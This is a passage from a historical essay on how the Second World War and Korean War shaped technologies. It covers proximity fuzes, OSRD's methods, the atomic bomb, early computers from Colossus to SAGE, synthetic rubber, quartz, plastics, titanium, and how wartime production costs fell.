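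OSRD authorised $26.4 million for fuze research, most of it under the new Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. By the end of the war American firms had made more than 20 million fuzes, each containing several valves, so the programme needed tens of millions of rugged miniature valves. A fuze with one bad valve was a dud or, worse, might explode early. Factories therefore had to test samples by firing them from guns, which no civilian customer would have required.

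A smaller fuze for mortar shells left even less room for wiring, so the National Bureau of Standards and Centralab, a Milwaukee firm, printed the connections in silver paint on a ceramic plate and added printed resistors. This saved space and replaced much of the hand soldering, but the printed version came too late to have much effect on the war. Brock, in *An Existential Entrepreneur*, sees military support for printed circuits as part of a longer pattern in which the armed forces paid for the research, helped to pay for the factories, and then bought the product with little regard to price. Brock lists assembly, reliability, cost, size and weight as obstacles, and the fuze had raised nearly all of them by 1945.

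### How OSRD chose and ran its projects

Radar and the fuze both depended on OSRD, whose methods were more varied than a single "wartime model". Ideas came from its own specialist sections, the armed services or Allied governments. A section drew up a plan with possible contractors, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on the plan at a weekly meeting, and Vannevar Bush made the final decision. His main criterion was whether a project would help win the current war, so he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars. By March 1944, according to The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research*, every new weapon had to show promise of reaching the field by the summer of 1945.

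This rule favoured technologies that were already close to working and institutions that were already strong. OSRD surveyed universities' staff and equipment in the summer of 1940, and preferred contractors that needed the fewest additions to either. Ten universities received 61.5% of its research money, and ten companies received another 12.5%.

OSRD's contracts typically ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that it would renew them if the work went well. They also covered overheads, which was new. Where the government had paid for a whole laboratory, as at MIT, it normally kept the patent rights.

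Whether to pursue one approach or several depended on what researchers already knew. Once they had the magnetron, radar research mostly meant improving a design and adapting it to new uses, so OSRD kept the work in one place. When someone suggested dividing the Radiation Laboratory among several universities, officials refused because the parts of a radar system depended so heavily on one another. In atomic research, nobody knew which method would work, so five efforts ran in parallel. In malaria research, chemists could test compounds separately, so OSRD spread the work across many laboratories.

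OSRD also made an unusual effort to get its research into use. Military liaison officers followed each project. A special office found manufacturers for trial batches, which ranged from a single radar set to thousands of rockets. Scientists went to the front with new equipment, because military testers often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. Germany and Japan did this less well. The radar on the German warship *Graf Spee* failed in October 1939 and took a week to repair, partly because the ship carried no manuals or circuit diagrams. In Japan, civilian scientists could not board the ships that carried their radar.

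Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying the OSRD model elsewhere. OSRD had an almost unlimited budget, a stock of prewar science to draw on and a military customer ready to use what it produced, whereas clean energy technology depends on adoption by private firms and households around the world. OSRD's leaders also wanted to promote their views on postwar policy, which may have coloured their accounts. Their organisation did not always run smoothly, as liaison officers changed frequently and research divisions fought over projects. Bush himself advised caution about using wartime methods in peacetime. OSRD's influence on later American patenting suggests that its work had lasting value, but does not show which of its methods were responsible.

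### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the clearest example of a new scientific discovery being put to use because of war. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium nuclei in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, just over six and a half years later.

For nearly three of those years, the American effort to build an atomic bomb was small. After Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt in 1939 about a possible German bomb, the army provided $6,000. In February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made the crucial calculation in Britain, finding that a bomb would need much less uranium than most physicists assumed. They had time for the problem partly because security rules kept them, as refugees, from working on radar. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the head of the American uranium committee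 locked the British reports in a safe without showing them to anyone. Mark Oliphant, who led the Birmingham group that had produced the magnetron, discovered this on a visit in August and began lobbying American scientists.

Roosevelt approved a serious investigation on 9 October 1941, and progress was rapid after that. By December 1942 he had authorised $400 million for plants. That much money was needed because the experimental reactor in Chicago, which first ran that month, would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

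People who worked on the project later said that the United States could never have built the bomb in peacetime, because Congress would not have allowed the spending. This is plausible for a weapon with no civilian buyer, although the people saying it were not neutral. It is less convincing for the reactor, because physicists published over a hundred papers on fission in 1939 and many already hoped to use it for power. The British committee thought reactors were promising but not worth pursuing until the war was over, whereas the Americans built them because they needed plutonium.

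Germany had discovered fission and was the first country to set up an office for its military use. According to a study by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the German and American programmes had spent similar amounts and achieved similar results by the winter of 1941–42. A year later Germany was hopelessly behind. Hitler's dismissal of the work as "Jewish physics" and an explosion that destroyed Werner Heisenberg's laboratory in Leipzig both hurt the programme. But the main reason, according to the study, was that Germany, in the middle of a long war, could not spare the enormous resources a bomb required. Much like Bush, German army officials asked whether a bomb could be ready before the fighting ended. They decided that it probably could not, and kept the research in the laboratory.

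## Electronic computers from code-breaking to air defence, 1939–1958

Unlike the atomic bomb, the electronic computer had civilian developers before the war. In 1939 most calculating machines used rotating wheels or relays, switches that an electric current opens and closes. George Stibitz built relay calculators from ordinary telephone parts at Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's *Creating the Computer* (1988), describes several American groups that were already trying valves instead. Neither their projects nor Stibitz's began with a military order. By 1940 John Atanasoff of Iowa State University had a working prototype of an electronic adder, and Joseph Desch and Robert Mumma of the National Cash Register Company (NCR) had a prototype electronic calculator. NCR was also sponsoring an electronic machine at MIT.

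The engineer Konrad Zuse started building calculators in Berlin in the 1930s with money from family and friends. In 1941, with some support from a German aeronautical research institute, he completed the Z3, a relay machine that followed a program punched into film. His colleague Helmut Schreyer proposed a large electronic version, but the German authorities declined to pay for it. An air raid destroyed the Z3 in 1943.

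The American armed forces were already paying for other kinds of calculating machine. The navy had a secret group at MIT build a fast code-breaking device in the late 1930s. The War Department funded much of the work on differential analysers, machines that solved equations by representing them with mechanical and electrical quantities. One at the army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland calculated firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim for a given range and conditions.

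### Colossus

Cost held back electronic switching before the war. Thomas Flowers was an engineer at the British Post Office, which ran the country's telephones. In *The Design of Colossus*, Flowers (1983) recalls that it was clear by 1939 that valves could replace every electromechanical switch in a telephone exchange, but that the result would have been much too expensive. Code-breaking then created a need for electronic switching "no matter what the cost".

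The German army encrypted its most important teleprinter messages with a cipher machine that had twelve wheels. To read a message, code-breakers at Bletchley Park had to find each wheel's starting position. Five of the wheels alone had 22 million possible combinations. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) explains the method that the mathematician Bill Tutte found in late 1942 for attacking these wheels two at a time. The first pair had 1,271 possible starting positions. A machine had to run through the whole message once for each of them, comparing the text with the output of the wheels and counting certain coincidences. The position with the highest count was probably the right one.

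For a message of 5,000 characters, this came to more than six million comparisons. At 5,000 characters a second, the speed Colossus eventually reached, the job took about 21 minutes. At that speed, the machine had 200 microseconds to complete several switching steps for each character. A valve circuit needed about 10 microseconds per step, but a relay needed at least 1,000 microseconds, which was too slow for the work.

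Bletchley Park's first machine for the job, Heath Robinson, read the message from one loop of paper tape and the wheel patterns from another. Sprockets kept the two tapes in step but damaged the paper at high speed. In February 1943 Flowers suggested generating the wheel patterns with valves, so that only the message would need a tape. Many engineers distrusted valves. *Making of Colossus* (1983), by Flowers's colleague Allen Coombs, quotes one of them: "Valves? Don't like them. Nasty things. They break." Flowers replied that the Post Office already ran thousands of valves, and that they seldom failed if nobody moved them or switched them off.

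Archival records show, according to Haigh and Priestley, that Bletchley Park's managers put Heath Robinson first but expected Flowers's electronic machine, Colossus, to follow. Churchill's military staff had authorised whatever labour and materials the programme needed. Popular accounts instead have Flowers building Colossus in defiance of the managers. The first Colossus, with about 1,500 valves, completed its first job on 5 February 1944. By March it was handling around 15 messages a day, compared with one for each Robinson. Later models had 2,400 valves and tested five starting positions at once. Ten Colossus machines were running when Germany surrendered.

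### ENIAC

The American army needed firing tables faster than its staff and differential analysers could calculate them. In August 1942 John Mauchly, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a high-speed valve calculator for this work, but the army's ballistics laboratory ignored him. The army was already working with Desch and Mumma at NCR, who had demonstrated electronic calculator circuits at Aberdeen. Late that year the navy took over the NCR laboratory for code-breaking, despite the army's protests. The army received Mauchly's proposal again in the spring of 1943 and signed a contract within six weeks. Flamm infers from these dates, and from an unpublished interview with Desch and Mumma, that losing the NCR team prompted the army to change its mind.

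The computing experts around Vannevar Bush at OSRD fiercely opposed the project. One of them, Samuel Caldwell of MIT, thought electronic equipment was still too unreliable for computation, and Stibitz recommended relays. A peacetime sponsor would probably have consulted the same people and taken their advice. The army went ahead because it needed the tables and because a failed machine would have cost little by wartime standards.

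Mauchly and the engineer J. Presper Eckert led the construction of the machine, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer (ENIAC). It had almost 18,000 valves, drew 174 kilowatts and cost almost $800,000. It was ready for testing in November 1945, too late to calculate any table for the war. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), its first job was an early calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

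### What later machines took from Colossus and ENIAC

Giving ENIAC a new problem was slow and difficult because its operators had to set switches by hand. In 1944 the Pennsylvania group began planning a successor, EDVAC, that would keep its program in the same memory as its data. Such a machine could switch tasks by reading in new instructions, and could alter its own instructions as it ran. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had joined the discussions while working on the atomic bomb, drafted a report on the design in April 1945. Only his name was on it, although many of the ideas came from the group, and historians still argue about the credit.

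Von Neumann's report on the EDVAC circulated widely, and army lawyers later ruled that its ideas were in the public domain. Maurice Wilkes came from England for a summer course at the University of Pennsylvania in 1946 and went on to build EDSAC, probably the first full-scale stored-program computer to operate. The design of von Neumann's own computer at Princeton, paid for largely by the armed services, was shared just as openly. Five American laboratories built official copies, and engineers in Sweden, Israel, Australia and Moscow built unofficial ones.

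Colossus could not spread in this way because the British government said nothing about it until October 1975, when it released photographs of the machine. Randell, in *The COLOSSUS*, calls this "an official silence lasting thirty-two years". A description of how it worked followed in 1983, and American documents explaining exactly what it was for came out in 1996, according to IEEE Spectrum's *UK Colossus Mark I First Started Cracking Wartime Codes 76 Years Ago*.

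If Britain had put the Colossus machines to scientific use in 1945, the personal computer and the internet would probably not have arrived a decade or more earlier, though the philosopher Jack Copeland has suggested they might have. Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, point out that Colossus could count but not multiply, and that its users could not fundamentally change its sequence of operations. Max Newman, the mathematician whose section used the machines, expected no further use for them once the German traffic stopped. He thought the counters would be valuable to computer builders, but mainly as parts.

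Wartime code-breaking machines influenced later computing mainly through the people who had worked on them. Newman went on to lead a computing group at Manchester, and Flowers believed that Colossus had got Newman and Alan Turing thinking about computers. In the United States, navy code-breakers founded Engineering Research Associates in 1946. By one estimate, the firm accounted for 80% of the value of all computers sold in the country through 1952. Ralph Palmer, who had worked at the navy's laboratory at NCR, led IBM's move into electronics. Secrecy kept the designs out of print, but people took their experience into industry, where only the firms that employed them benefited.

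### Whirlwind and core memory

In 1944 the US Navy asked MIT for a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Jay Forrester, a graduate student, led the project. The simulator needed a computer that worked in real time, responding to a pilot's movements as they happened. Forrester's group first tried an analogue machine, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, but by autumn 1945 they had not been able to make it fast or flexible enough. At a conference at MIT that October they learned about ENIAC and EDVAC, and soon switched to a digital computer, Whirlwind.

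For the 1949 budget year MIT asked the Office of Naval Research for almost $1.5 million for Whirlwind, about 80% of that office's budget for mathematics. By 1950 the simulator had been almost forgotten, and a review panel concluded that year that the machine lacked a suitable purpose. But the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began in June 1950. The US Air Force wanted a way to track incoming bombers, and it took over most of the funding as the navy withdrew. The navy's research office eventually spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the air force $13.8 million.

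The extra money helped to solve the problem of memory. Most early computers stored numbers as pulses of sound travelling through tubes of mercury, a technique borrowed from radar. The computer had to wait for the right pulse to come round, which was too slow for Whirlwind. Storing the data as charges on cathode-ray tubes was faster but unreliable. In 1949 Forrester began working with small magnetic rings, called cores. Each core stored one binary digit as the direction in which a current had magnetised it, and the computer could reach any core directly. By 1953 core memory had replaced the tubes in Whirlwind, with an access time of 9 microseconds. It remained the main form of computer memory until the early 1970s.

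An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at the electronics company RCA were exploring similar ideas in the same year as Forrester, so somebody would probably have invented core memory at about that time without Whirlwind. But neither man's work was entirely independent of military money. Wang's laboratory built computers for the navy, and RCA had been developing memory for von Neumann's project. The air force's main contribution was paying to turn the idea into a reliable product.

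### SAGE

The SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) air-defence system grew out of Whirlwind. MIT set up the Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to develop it. Radar stations, ships and aircraft sent data to a direction centre, where a computer combined the reports and displayed them on screens so operators could identify and follow aircraft. The first centre opened in 1958, and by 1963 there were 23, each with one computer running and another on standby. The estimated total cost was $8 billion to $12 billion.

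SAGE was out of date by the time it was complete, because the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles. The National Research Council still considers it a technical success, but according to *History of Computing #1*, from Dr. Dobb's, it failed to meet its overall objectives. The air force was satisfied enough to continue in the same direction. In the late 1950s it began developing nearly two dozen command systems, most of them descended from SAGE (Volmar, *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, 2018).

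IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million, or about $9 million per machine. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 of its employees worked on the project. The company gained experience in making core memory and linking distant users to a central computer, and applied this experience to SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964. Other firms gained staff trained by the organisation that wrote much of the SAGE software. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 people, 6,000 of whom had left for other employers. Its policy was not to match outside salary offers.

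Military orders also interrupted IBM's commercial plans. At the end of 1949 the company had started work on a magnetic-tape computer for business records. When the Korean War began, it moved engineers from that project to a "Defense Calculator", later called the 701, after a survey of government needs found enough demand for about twenty. IBM demonstrated the 701 in 1952 but did not deliver the business machine, the 702, until 1954. The two shared important technology, so the 702 may have benefited from work on the 701, but IBM clearly put scientific and military users first because of the war.

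### How much of the research the government paid for

By 1950 the US government was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on computer research and development, nearly all of it military. *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* (Flamm, 2001) estimates that the government paid for perhaps 60% of computer manufacturers' research and development in the 1950s. By the mid-1960s its share had fallen to about a third. At IBM, federal contracts covered more than half of research and development in the 1950s and still covered about 35% in 1963.

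These shares do not directly measure how much faster computers arrived. If the government had paid for less, manufacturers might have spent more of their own money, though their behaviour at the time suggests they would not have made up the difference soon. Government orders mattered as well as grants. About eighty organisations produced computers in the United States during the 1950s, and the military or its contractors paid for the first machine that most of them built. Even the IBM 650, a small business computer that sold more than a thousand units, went ahead partly because IBM's Washington office promised to sell fifty to the government.

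### Would computers have come at the same time anyway?

The case that war made little difference rests on the projects of 1939 and 1940. Atanasoff, NCR, MIT and Zuse were all working on automatic calculation before their governments asked for it, and IBM had a small electronics group. War work then stopped several of these efforts. NCR's team went to work for the army and then the navy, and the MIT researchers joined the atomic programme. IBM's first electronic calculator, the 603, came out of its prewar research but reached customers only after the war, so the war may have delayed simple electronic calculators.

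There was also civilian demand for computers. The Census Bureau was the first customer for UNIVAC, the commercial computer that Eckert and Mauchly designed after ENIAC, and received its machine in 1951. A stored-program computer also did not require a wartime budget. The National Bureau of Standards completed SEAC in 1950, after two years, for an estimated $188,000, which was less than a quarter of ENIAC's cost and within the means of a large company. The price was low partly because of earlier government spending. SEAC's design followed EDVAC's, and its logic circuits used germanium diodes, which wartime radar research had greatly improved. The air force paid for SEAC itself.

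The opposite case, that war brought the computer forward by years, rests on how reluctant others were to fund it. The founders of Engineering Research Associates approached seventeen companies and various individuals, and all refused to invest. IBM's senior engineers advised against building computers, and its managers saw no commercial market for them. Howard Aiken, who had designed a large relay calculator at Harvard, thought there would never be enough work for more than one or two machines like Eckert and Mauchly's. Their company ran out of money, and they sold it to the office-equipment maker Remington Rand in 1950.

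This evidence is stronger for large general-purpose computers than for calculators. No prewar project called for anything close to 18,000 valves, and it is hard to name a civilian sponsor who would have paid for ENIAC in 1943. Eckert also credited experience with radar electronics for the skill needed to build fast pulse circuits. Without the war, large general-purpose computers would therefore probably have arrived several years later. Ruttan's imagined date of 1960 for the first commercial computer may be too late, because IBM was selling electronic calculators in the late 1940s and had begun a business computer by the end of 1949. However, Palmer and many other engineers behind those products had learned their electronics in war work, so IBM's actual progress is a poor guide to what it would have done without the war.

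NCR is perhaps the most telling example. It was among the leaders in 1940, and during the war its laboratory grew from 20 people to a peak of 1,100. When the navy asked it to keep making high-speed machines, the company declined and returned to its profitable office equipment. It entered the computer business in 1953 by buying a firm that had grown through air force and aerospace contracts.

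## Synthetic rubber, quartz, plastics and titanium, 1939–1957

Rubber, unlike the electronic computer, had an enormous civilian market before the war. The United States used 781,259 long tons of natural rubber in 1941 (a long ton is slightly more than a metric ton), and about 70% of its rubber went into tyres. Almost all of the natural rubber came from Southeast Asia. Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled most of the region's plantations, cutting off 97% of the US supply, according to *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025). The American stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,152 tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate.

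### A German invention

Natural rubber consists of long, coiled chains of a small molecule called isoprene. The rubber tree links these molecules into chains, a process called polymerisation. Manufacturers then heat the rubber with sulphur, which ties the chains together so that the material keeps its shape.

The main wartime substitute for natural rubber was Buna S, which Americans renamed GR-S, for "government rubber" and styrene. Its chains combined butadiene and styrene in a ratio of about three to one. Chemists added a modifier to keep the chains short, because otherwise the rubber was too stiff to make into tyres. Styrene was already on the market, but butadiene, a gas that could be made from petroleum or alcohol, had no other commercial use, so hardly anyone had produced it in quantity.

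Preparation for war paid for the first large-scale production of the synthetic rubber Buna S, but not for its invention. The German chemical company I.G. Farben developed it around 1930. Solo (1959), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate, explains that the company originally wanted to sell it to American tyre makers. The Nazi government then took it up as part of a drive for self-sufficiency that began in 1934. German use of synthetic rubber rose from 5,000 tons in 1938 to 90,000 in 1943.

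Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to Buna S and had shared patents with I.G. Farben since the late 1920s. It began urging military planners to consider synthetic rubber in January 1939. In July 1940 a government advisory committee proposed enough capacity to make 100,000 tons a year. Jesse Jones, who controlled much of the government's lending, thought this excessive and cancelled the programme in February 1941. Three months later he agreed to 40,000 tons. Field (2023) notes in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* that work had not begun on a single butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Fear of war had been enough to get radar built in Britain, but getting synthetic rubber plants built in the United States took an actual loss of supply. The target rose to 400,000 tons in January 1942 and 700,000 in March.

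### Shared patents and government plants

Twelve days after Pearl Harbor, companies signed an agreement to share patents and technical information on GR-S. Similar agreements on butadiene and styrene followed within three months. The government paid no royalties on GR-S itself, because Standard contributed its rights and officials seized those of I.G. Farben. The government paid a fixed royalty on butadiene, and four oil companies divided most of that money.

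The government also paid about $700 million for the 51 factories and hired private companies to run them at cost plus a fixed fee. Construction could be fast. At Institute, West Virginia, nearly 7,000 men worked 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, at the peak. Work on the rubber units there began in August 1942, and the first shipment left on 31 March 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

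Planning was much less impressive. The Rubber Survey Committee, which President Roosevelt appointed in August 1942, found that officials had relied on one part-time technical adviser and on industry committees. Jones told it he had not known that rubber could be made from alcohol: "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it." The committee kept the existing plans, because changing them would have caused delays, and raised the GR-S target to 845,000 tons. To make existing tyres last, it recommended petrol rationing and a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour.

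American firms made at most a few hundred tons of GR-S in 1941. PSLC, a teaching site on polymers, gives the figures for the following years.

| Year | GR-S output, long tons | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | – |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 |

A plaque in Akron, Ohio, reproduced in HMDB's *United States Synthetic Rubber Program 1939-1945*, credits "a unique spirit of technical cooperation" for this growth. Solo calls the programme a failure by its own targets. The committee had expected 1943 to be the critical year and wanted 450,000 tons of GR-S, but factories made only about 40% of that. The shortfall did less harm than it might have because the Allies put off the invasion of France until 1944.

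Much of the delay came from the decision to make most of the butadiene from petroleum. The petroleum plants used complicated new processes and competed with aviation-fuel production for equipment, labour and raw materials. Alcohol plants were simpler, and other countries had already used the method. Under pressure from farm-state senators, officials had increased the share of butadiene to be made from alcohol in May 1942. The alcohol plants supplied more than 80% of American butadiene in 1943, and ran at up to 213% of their rated capacity.

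Solo calculates that the alcohol plants and another 163,000 tons of capacity could have met the wartime peak in butadiene output. The government had built 415,500 tons of capacity to make butadiene from petroleum, and Solo considers nearly all of it a waste for the purpose of winning the war. However, petroleum was the cheaper raw material in the long run, and the postwar industry was built on it. The petroleum plants may therefore have contributed more to civilian production than any other part of the programme.

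GR-S also could not fully replace natural rubber. Most products needed some natural rubber mixed in, and large truck and aircraft tyres had to be made entirely of it. By late 1944 the country had more synthetic rubber than it could use, while its stock of natural rubber had fallen to 93,650 tons.

### Would a stockpile have been better?

Field argues that the United States could have avoided the need for synthetic rubber by buying more natural rubber before the war. Replacing all the synthetic rubber made during the war would have taken another 1.34 million tons, which would have cost about $600 million at 20 cents a pound, plus $180 million for storage. Building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost about $2.16 billion.

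The saving is probably overstated. The calculation assumes that the price would have stayed at 20 cents while the government bought more additional rubber than the country imported in all of 1941. Field points out that Asian growers had spare capacity, but finding enough ships might have been harder than finding the rubber. The comparison also charges the whole cost of the plants to the war, although many were still producing ten years later. Still, a stockpile would clearly have been less risky than an untested industry.

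A stockpile would also have left the United States without a large synthetic rubber industry in 1945, so the way a government meets a shortage can matter as much for technology as the shortage itself. Companies had little reason to build such an industry in peacetime, because synthetic rubber cost more than natural rubber. I.G. Farben and Standard had tried to interest American tyre makers in Buna S in 1938 and 1939, but its price was too high to compete. In 1946 the government could not find enough buyers for its main rubber plants, even though they were already working. Without the war, private firms would have been very unlikely to build anything comparable by then. The war probably brought mass production forward by several years, and perhaps by a decade, but nobody appears to have calculated the gain.

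### Solo's criticism of the research

Once the plants were running, the government wanted better and cheaper synthetic rubber, including one good enough for heavy tyres. By 1952 it had spent nearly $41 million on research, about 60% of it at industrial companies and most of the rest at universities. Solo finds that almost every important improvement in the decade after the war came from companies outside this programme.

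The most important was "cold rubber", a stronger version of GR-S made by polymerising the ingredients at a lower temperature. The tyre company Goodrich had held nine patents on a cold process since before the war and proposed using it during the war, but officials refused because refrigeration equipment was scarce. Afterwards Goodrich could not profit from developing the idea because it had a government research contract covering GR-S. Phillips Petroleum, which had no such contract, developed German research into a working process. The government began supporting it only in 1949. With improved carbon black, a powder that strengthens rubber, cold rubber made better tyre treads than natural rubber.

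Oil-extended rubber had a similar history. Emmet Pfau, a young chemist at Goodrich, thought that manufacturers could leave the chains long and soften the rubber with cheap oil instead of a modifier. Goodrich was not interested, so Pfau moved to General Tire, another firm without a research contract. General Tire would have had to reveal the process to test it in the government plants it operated, so it developed the process with a Canadian company, Polymer Corporation, in 1951. The new rubber was better for treads, and its raw materials cost perhaps 20% less.

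Solo blames the incentives. A company running a government plant received the same fee and royalty whether or not it improved the process, and had to share what it discovered. A better process could reduce the company's royalties by replacing the one its own patents covered. The patent pool had helped companies start production quickly in 1942, but it gave them little reason to improve the process later.

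Canada's government-owned company, Polymer, had to make a profit to survive, and it developed new products and processes, so government ownership was not the problem in itself. After Canadian drivers had trouble with their inner tubes, Polymer also found a way to stop butyl rubber, another synthetic, from cracking in cold weather.

The criticism is persuasive about new products but may be too harsh on the research overall. Solo counts improvements that reached the factory, which gives little credit to basic studies of polymers or to the chemists who trained on them. Government money also paid for much of the later development of cold rubber. And the evidence is a handful of inventions, so one or two successes inside the programme would have changed the conclusion.

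### After the sale

The government sold its remaining synthetic rubber plants in 1955, and most went to the companies that had been running them. All but one of the GR-S plants on offer received only one bid. Outsiders had reason to be wary, because the operators had built their own patented processes into the plants and intended to charge any new owner for them. Standard listed 163 patents on butyl rubber alone.

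Six months after the sale, Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone each announced that they had made a close copy of natural rubber from isoprene. The government had wanted such a material for heavy tyres all along. Solo takes the timing as further proof that the research programme had failed to give companies a reason to succeed. The companies had probably done much of the work while the government still owned the plants, since six months is very little time to develop a new rubber. But the timing was also partly luck, because Goodrich's method used a type of catalyst that the German chemist Karl Ziegler had discovered only in 1953. Even a better-run programme could not have taken that route much sooner.

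By 1956 synthetic rubber made up about 60% of the new rubber used in the United States. The wartime factories had a lasting civilian market, partly because they made something motorists already needed.

### Quartz, polyethylene and PTFE

Quartz crystals kept military radios on the right frequency. A voltage makes quartz change shape, and a thin plate of it vibrates at a frequency that depends mainly on its thickness. Pierre and Jacques Curie discovered the underlying effect in 1880, and broadcasters and radio amateurs were using quartz to control their transmitters in the 1920s. American factories made roughly 100,000 crystal units a year before the war and tens of millions during it. Workers cut each plate from natural quartz, most of it from Brazil, and ground it to a precise thickness. Grinding damaged the surface, which made many early units drift off frequency after a few months, until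 manufacturers learned to remove the damaged layer with acid. Military users needed consistent quality as well as quantity, as they did with the silicon and germanium in radar detectors.

Polyethylene came out of high-pressure experiments at the British company ICI in March 1933. ICI first planned to use it to insulate undersea telephone cables, and opened its first full-scale plant on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. Polyethylene was then needed more urgently for cables in airborne radar sets, because it is flexible and absorbs very little of a high-frequency signal. British output grew roughly tenfold during the war, from a very small base, and American companies began making it in 1943. Squeeze bottles and kitchenware followed in the late 1940s. Because ICI already planned to use polyethylene in telephone cables, the war probably affected the scale of early production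 more than its start date.

Roy Plunkett, a chemist at Du Pont, discovered PTFE, now best known as Teflon, by accident in April 1938. He opened a cylinder that should have contained a gas for making refrigerants and found a white powder. It resisted almost every chemical, but it was expensive, and it was hard to shape because it does not flow properly when it melts. The atomic bomb programme needed seals and coatings that could withstand uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas used to separate uranium, and was willing to pay for them. Du Pont made PTFE only on a small scale during the war. Industrial customers began buying it in the late 1940s, and non-stick pans appeared in France in the mid-1950s. Without the war, PTFE would have been more likely than polyethylene to stay in the laboratory for years, because it had no obvious civilian buyer at such a high price.

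### Titanium and the single buyer

Titanium is about as strong as many steels but little more than half as heavy, and it resists corrosion. Chemists had known of the element since 1791, but the metal is hard to extract because it reacts with oxygen, nitrogen and carbon when hot. In the 1930s William Kroll, a metallurgist in Luxembourg, worked out a practical method. The ore is first converted into titanium tetrachloride, a liquid that can be purified by distillation. This then reacts with molten magnesium in a sealed vessel filled with an inert gas:

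TiCl4 + 2Mg → Ti + 2MgCl2

The Kroll process produces titanium as a porous metal called sponge, which has to be melted and shaped. The US Bureau of Mines improved the process during the 1940s, and Du Pont began commercial production in 1948.

Jet aircraft needed a light metal that could withstand heat, and the Korean War made the US government willing to pay for a new titanium industry. The government lent money for plants, let companies write off their investment quickly for tax purposes, and agreed to buy titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, that they could not sell elsewhere. Annual American output rose from a few tons in 1948 to around 17,000 tons in 1957, while the price of sponge roughly halved.

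Nearly all of this titanium went into military aircraft and their engines. In 1957 the Defense Department cut its aircraft orders as it shifted money to missiles, and sponge output fell by about three quarters the following year. Several producers soon left the business. Purchase guarantees had protected them from the risk of building too much capacity, but these producers still had few customers outside the military.

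After the slump, producers still knew how to make titanium, and its price stayed below its earlier level. Airliner manufacturers and chemical plants later became important customers. But a fall in cost helps civilians only if the product becomes cheap enough for them, and in 1957 titanium was still too expensive for most uses. Synthetic rubber also lost its military market in 1945, but it could replace natural rubber, which people were already buying.

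The table uses 1939 as the outbreak of war for every material except titanium, for which it uses the start of the Korean War in 1950.

| Material | Discovery | State at outbreak | Growth in output | Later civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-S rubber | Around 1930, Germany | In production in Germany, barely made in the United States | About 200-fold in the United States, 1942–45 | Car tyres |
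| Quartz crystals | Effect found in 1880, radio use from the 1920s | Small industry | More than 100-fold | Radio, clocks and watches |
| Polyethylene | 1933, Britain | First full-scale plant just opening | Roughly tenfold in Britain | Bottles and kitchenware, late 1940s |
| PTFE | 1938, United States | Laboratory material | Small-scale production from almost nothing | Industrial parts, late 1940s; non-stick pans, mid-1950s |
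| Titanium | Element 1791, Kroll process 1930s | Commercial production two years old | More than 1,000-fold, 1948–57, then a fall of three quarters | Airliners and chemical plants |

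## How fast wartime production costs fell, and why, 1940–1945

The Second World War offers some of the best evidence on whether expanding output makes a product cheaper, because governments bought weapons for reasons that had little to do with price. For almost any product that became cheaper as output grew, it is hard to tell whether the growth lowered the price. Titanium, for example, became cheaper as military orders expanded its output, but the process was young and might have improved anyway.

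### Why peacetime prices can mislead

In peacetime, making more of a product may lower its cost, but a lower price also attracts more buyers. Suppose workers learn nothing from production, and advances elsewhere cut a product's cost and price by 5% a year. If demand grows by 5% a year on its own, and by another 1% for every 1% cut in price, sales grow by about 10% a year, and eventually so does cumulative production. A plot of cost against cumulative production would then show cost falling by roughly 30% with each doubling, even though production had no effect on cost. The economist William Nordhaus set out the algebra behind this problem in 2014.

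Even if buyers ignored the price, steady growth would make it hard to tell whether costs fell because of cumulative production or the passage of time. When output grows by 20% a year for a long time, cumulative production also grows by about 20% a year. If cost falls by 6% a year over the same period, Wright's law fits the figures perfectly with b at about 0.34, but a formula in which cost falls by 6% a year regardless of volume fits them equally well.

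Economists can add a time trend to their calculations, but with peacetime data this makes the results very unstable. Lafond and colleagues point out that in the data Nordhaus used, adding a trend changed some estimates of the effect of experience more than tenfold. Researchers studying renewable energy have had similar trouble.

### Orders that followed the fighting

American defence spending rose almost thirty-fold between 1940 and 1942. Planners kept revising their orders as strategy changed and as commanders overseas asked for different equipment. Production levelled off in 1943 and 1944 and fell in 1945. When output drops, cumulative production grows more slowly. If costs also start falling more slowly, production probably matters, but if they keep falling as fast as before, the main cause is probably the passage of time.

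Wartime output could rise and fall quickly. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 vehicles a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each vehicle kept falling after the peak, roughly in line with the growth in cumulative production, so the monthly rate of output cannot explain the improvement.

Price still had some influence on orders. Officials may have favoured the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and an efficient supplier could hope for more work. However, most manufacturers were already close to full capacity, so officials had little choice, and they could not replace bombers with fighters, however cheap the fighters were.

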